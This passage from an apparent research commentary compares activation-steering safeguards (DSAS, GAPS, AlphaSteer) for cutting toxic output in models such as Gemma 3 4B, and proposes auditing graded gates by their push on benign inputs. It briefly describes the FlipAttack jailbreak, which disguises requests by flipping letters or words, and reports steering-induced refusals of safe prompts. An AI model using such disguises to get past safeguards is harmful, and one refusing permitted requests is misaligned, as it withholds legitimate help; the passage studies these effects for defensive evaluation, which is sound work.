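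where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the curve at the current value $h_d$. In other words, the toxic curve has to be higher at that point. If the two curves have means of 2 and 0 and equal widths, the neuron gets steering whenever its value is above 1.

If the toxic and non-toxic curves have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the toxic curve is also higher at every value below about −2.6. GAPS would push a neuron in that range further toward the non-toxic side, even though it is already well over on that side. Such values should be rare on text similar to the training data, but perhaps less so on unfamiliar inputs.

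The rule also assumes that toxic and non-toxic contexts are equally common. The researchers note that someone who expects mostly benign traffic could lower the prior probability of toxicity, which would make the mask steer less often.

### From 6.52% to 0.48%

The main experiment used 500 toxic prompts with ten continuations each. The limits were the same as for DSAS, except that the MMLU score was the average probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. On Gemma 3 4B, perplexity therefore had to stay below about 16.86 and the MMLU score above about 0.568.

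| Set-up on Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| DSAS with separability mask | 2.06% | 0.571 | 16.34 |
| DSAS with posterior mask | 1.26% | 0.572 | 15.29 |
| DSAS with both masks (GAPS) | 0.48% | 0.569 | 16.54 |

Of 5,000 continuations, 326 were toxic without steering, 176 with DSAS and 24 with DSAS and GAPS together. Perplexity rose by 3.0% with the combination but fell by 1.9% with DSAS alone. The researchers say they compare the methods at a matched loss of capability, but they only set upper limits on that loss, and DSAS alone stayed further below them. Their curves over many steering strengths are a fairer comparison and also favour GAPS, which had equal or lower perplexity at the same toxicity.

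The researchers chose the cut-off of $7\sigma_0$ after trying five values in this same experiment, but this makes little difference because toxicity was between 0.40% and 0.70% for all five.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Qwen 3 1.7B, GAPS reduced toxicity from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32%, but the posterior mask alone did better, at 1.86%. In another test, the models had to avoid seven concepts, such as football and babies. With DSAS, Qwen mentioned them 66% as often as it did without steering, and adding GAPS only reduced this to 59%.

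### Fluency on the replies that needed steering

The perplexity figures for DSAS and GAPS come from Wikipedia sentences, which are benign inputs. They show how little the gates disturb ordinary text, but not whether answers to toxic prompts still make sense.

A better gate makes this blind spot larger. If a gate is almost closed on Wikipedia and MMLU, raising the steering strength barely worsens results on them, so the limits allow much stronger steering, which then applies in full to the replies to toxic prompts.

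The damage doesn't show up in a toxicity score either, because nonsense is rarely toxic. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied an always-on vector at a different point in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity fell to 0%, but perplexity was above 100 and MMLU accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing.

GAPS may well improve the steered replies, since it changes fewer neurons for the same strength, but its lower toxicity doesn't show that it does. Judges could test this directly by rating the same 5,000 continuations for coherence and relevance, with and without the masks, at strengths that give equal toxicity.

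### Auditing a gate that never quite closes

Like Dr. No's gate, these graded methods have no exact false-trigger rate, so their benign cost depends on how harm grows with strength.

Suppose an on/off gate steers 10% of benign prompts at full strength, and a graded gate steers all of them at a tenth of full strength. The average strength is the same. If the model refuses only when steering exceeds 80% of full strength, the on/off gate causes refusals on 10% of benign prompts and the graded gate causes none. But if weak steering makes answers slightly worse, the graded gate does this on every benign prompt, and counting refusals would not detect it.

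Refusal seems to have a sharp threshold. On one version of FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping letters or words, AlphaSteer blocked 2% of attacks at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. If benign prompts behave similarly, one that gets 80% of the steering may look unaffected in a refusal test, even though slightly stronger steering would make the model refuse.

AlphaSteer's results on benign tasks show signs of both kinds of harm. At the chosen settings, its AlpacaEval win rate was 48.1% to 48.5% on the three main models, compared with 50% for the unsteered models. A gap that small could be chance, but on Llama it widened steadily as the researchers treated more directions as empty. Compliance on XSTest's safe prompts fell by 1 to 3 points on all five models they tested, including two smaller ones.

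The old false-trigger rate has a natural replacement, which is a curve. For every level $t$ between 0 and 1, it gives the share of benign inputs that get more than that fraction of the full push. The area under it is the average strength:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \int_0^1 \Pr(g > t)\,dt.$$

The curve for an on/off gate is flat at the false-trigger rate, while a graded gate's curve distinguishes many weak pushes from a few strong ones. Applying this to DSAS would first require averaging over tokens and layers. AlphaSteer's score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the range would need to be extended.

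GAPS is harder to summarise because it makes a separate decision for each of Gemma's 2,560 neurons at every token. Many of those decisions are bound to be wrong. For a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 and equally wide benign and toxic curves, the posterior mask is open on about 46% of benign tokens and 54% of toxic ones. Only the overall gate keeps the push small on harmless text, so an audit should measure the size of the final push, not the share of neurons it affects.

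Plotting the same curve for target inputs would reveal a gate that no longer distinguishes them from benign ones, because the two curves would be nearly identical. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to DSAS's training data, the gates steered every input at about half strength. They describe this as a safe fallback because the trade-off is then no worse than with always-on steering. But an operator who saw toxicity drop could still wrongly believe that the gates were leaving benign inputs alone.

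Graded methods could also leave some inputs completely unsteered by setting every strength below a small cut-off to zero. The share of benign inputs above the cut-off would again be a false-trigger rate. Some target inputs would lose weak steering, but that steering would have had little effect if refusal depends on passing a threshold.
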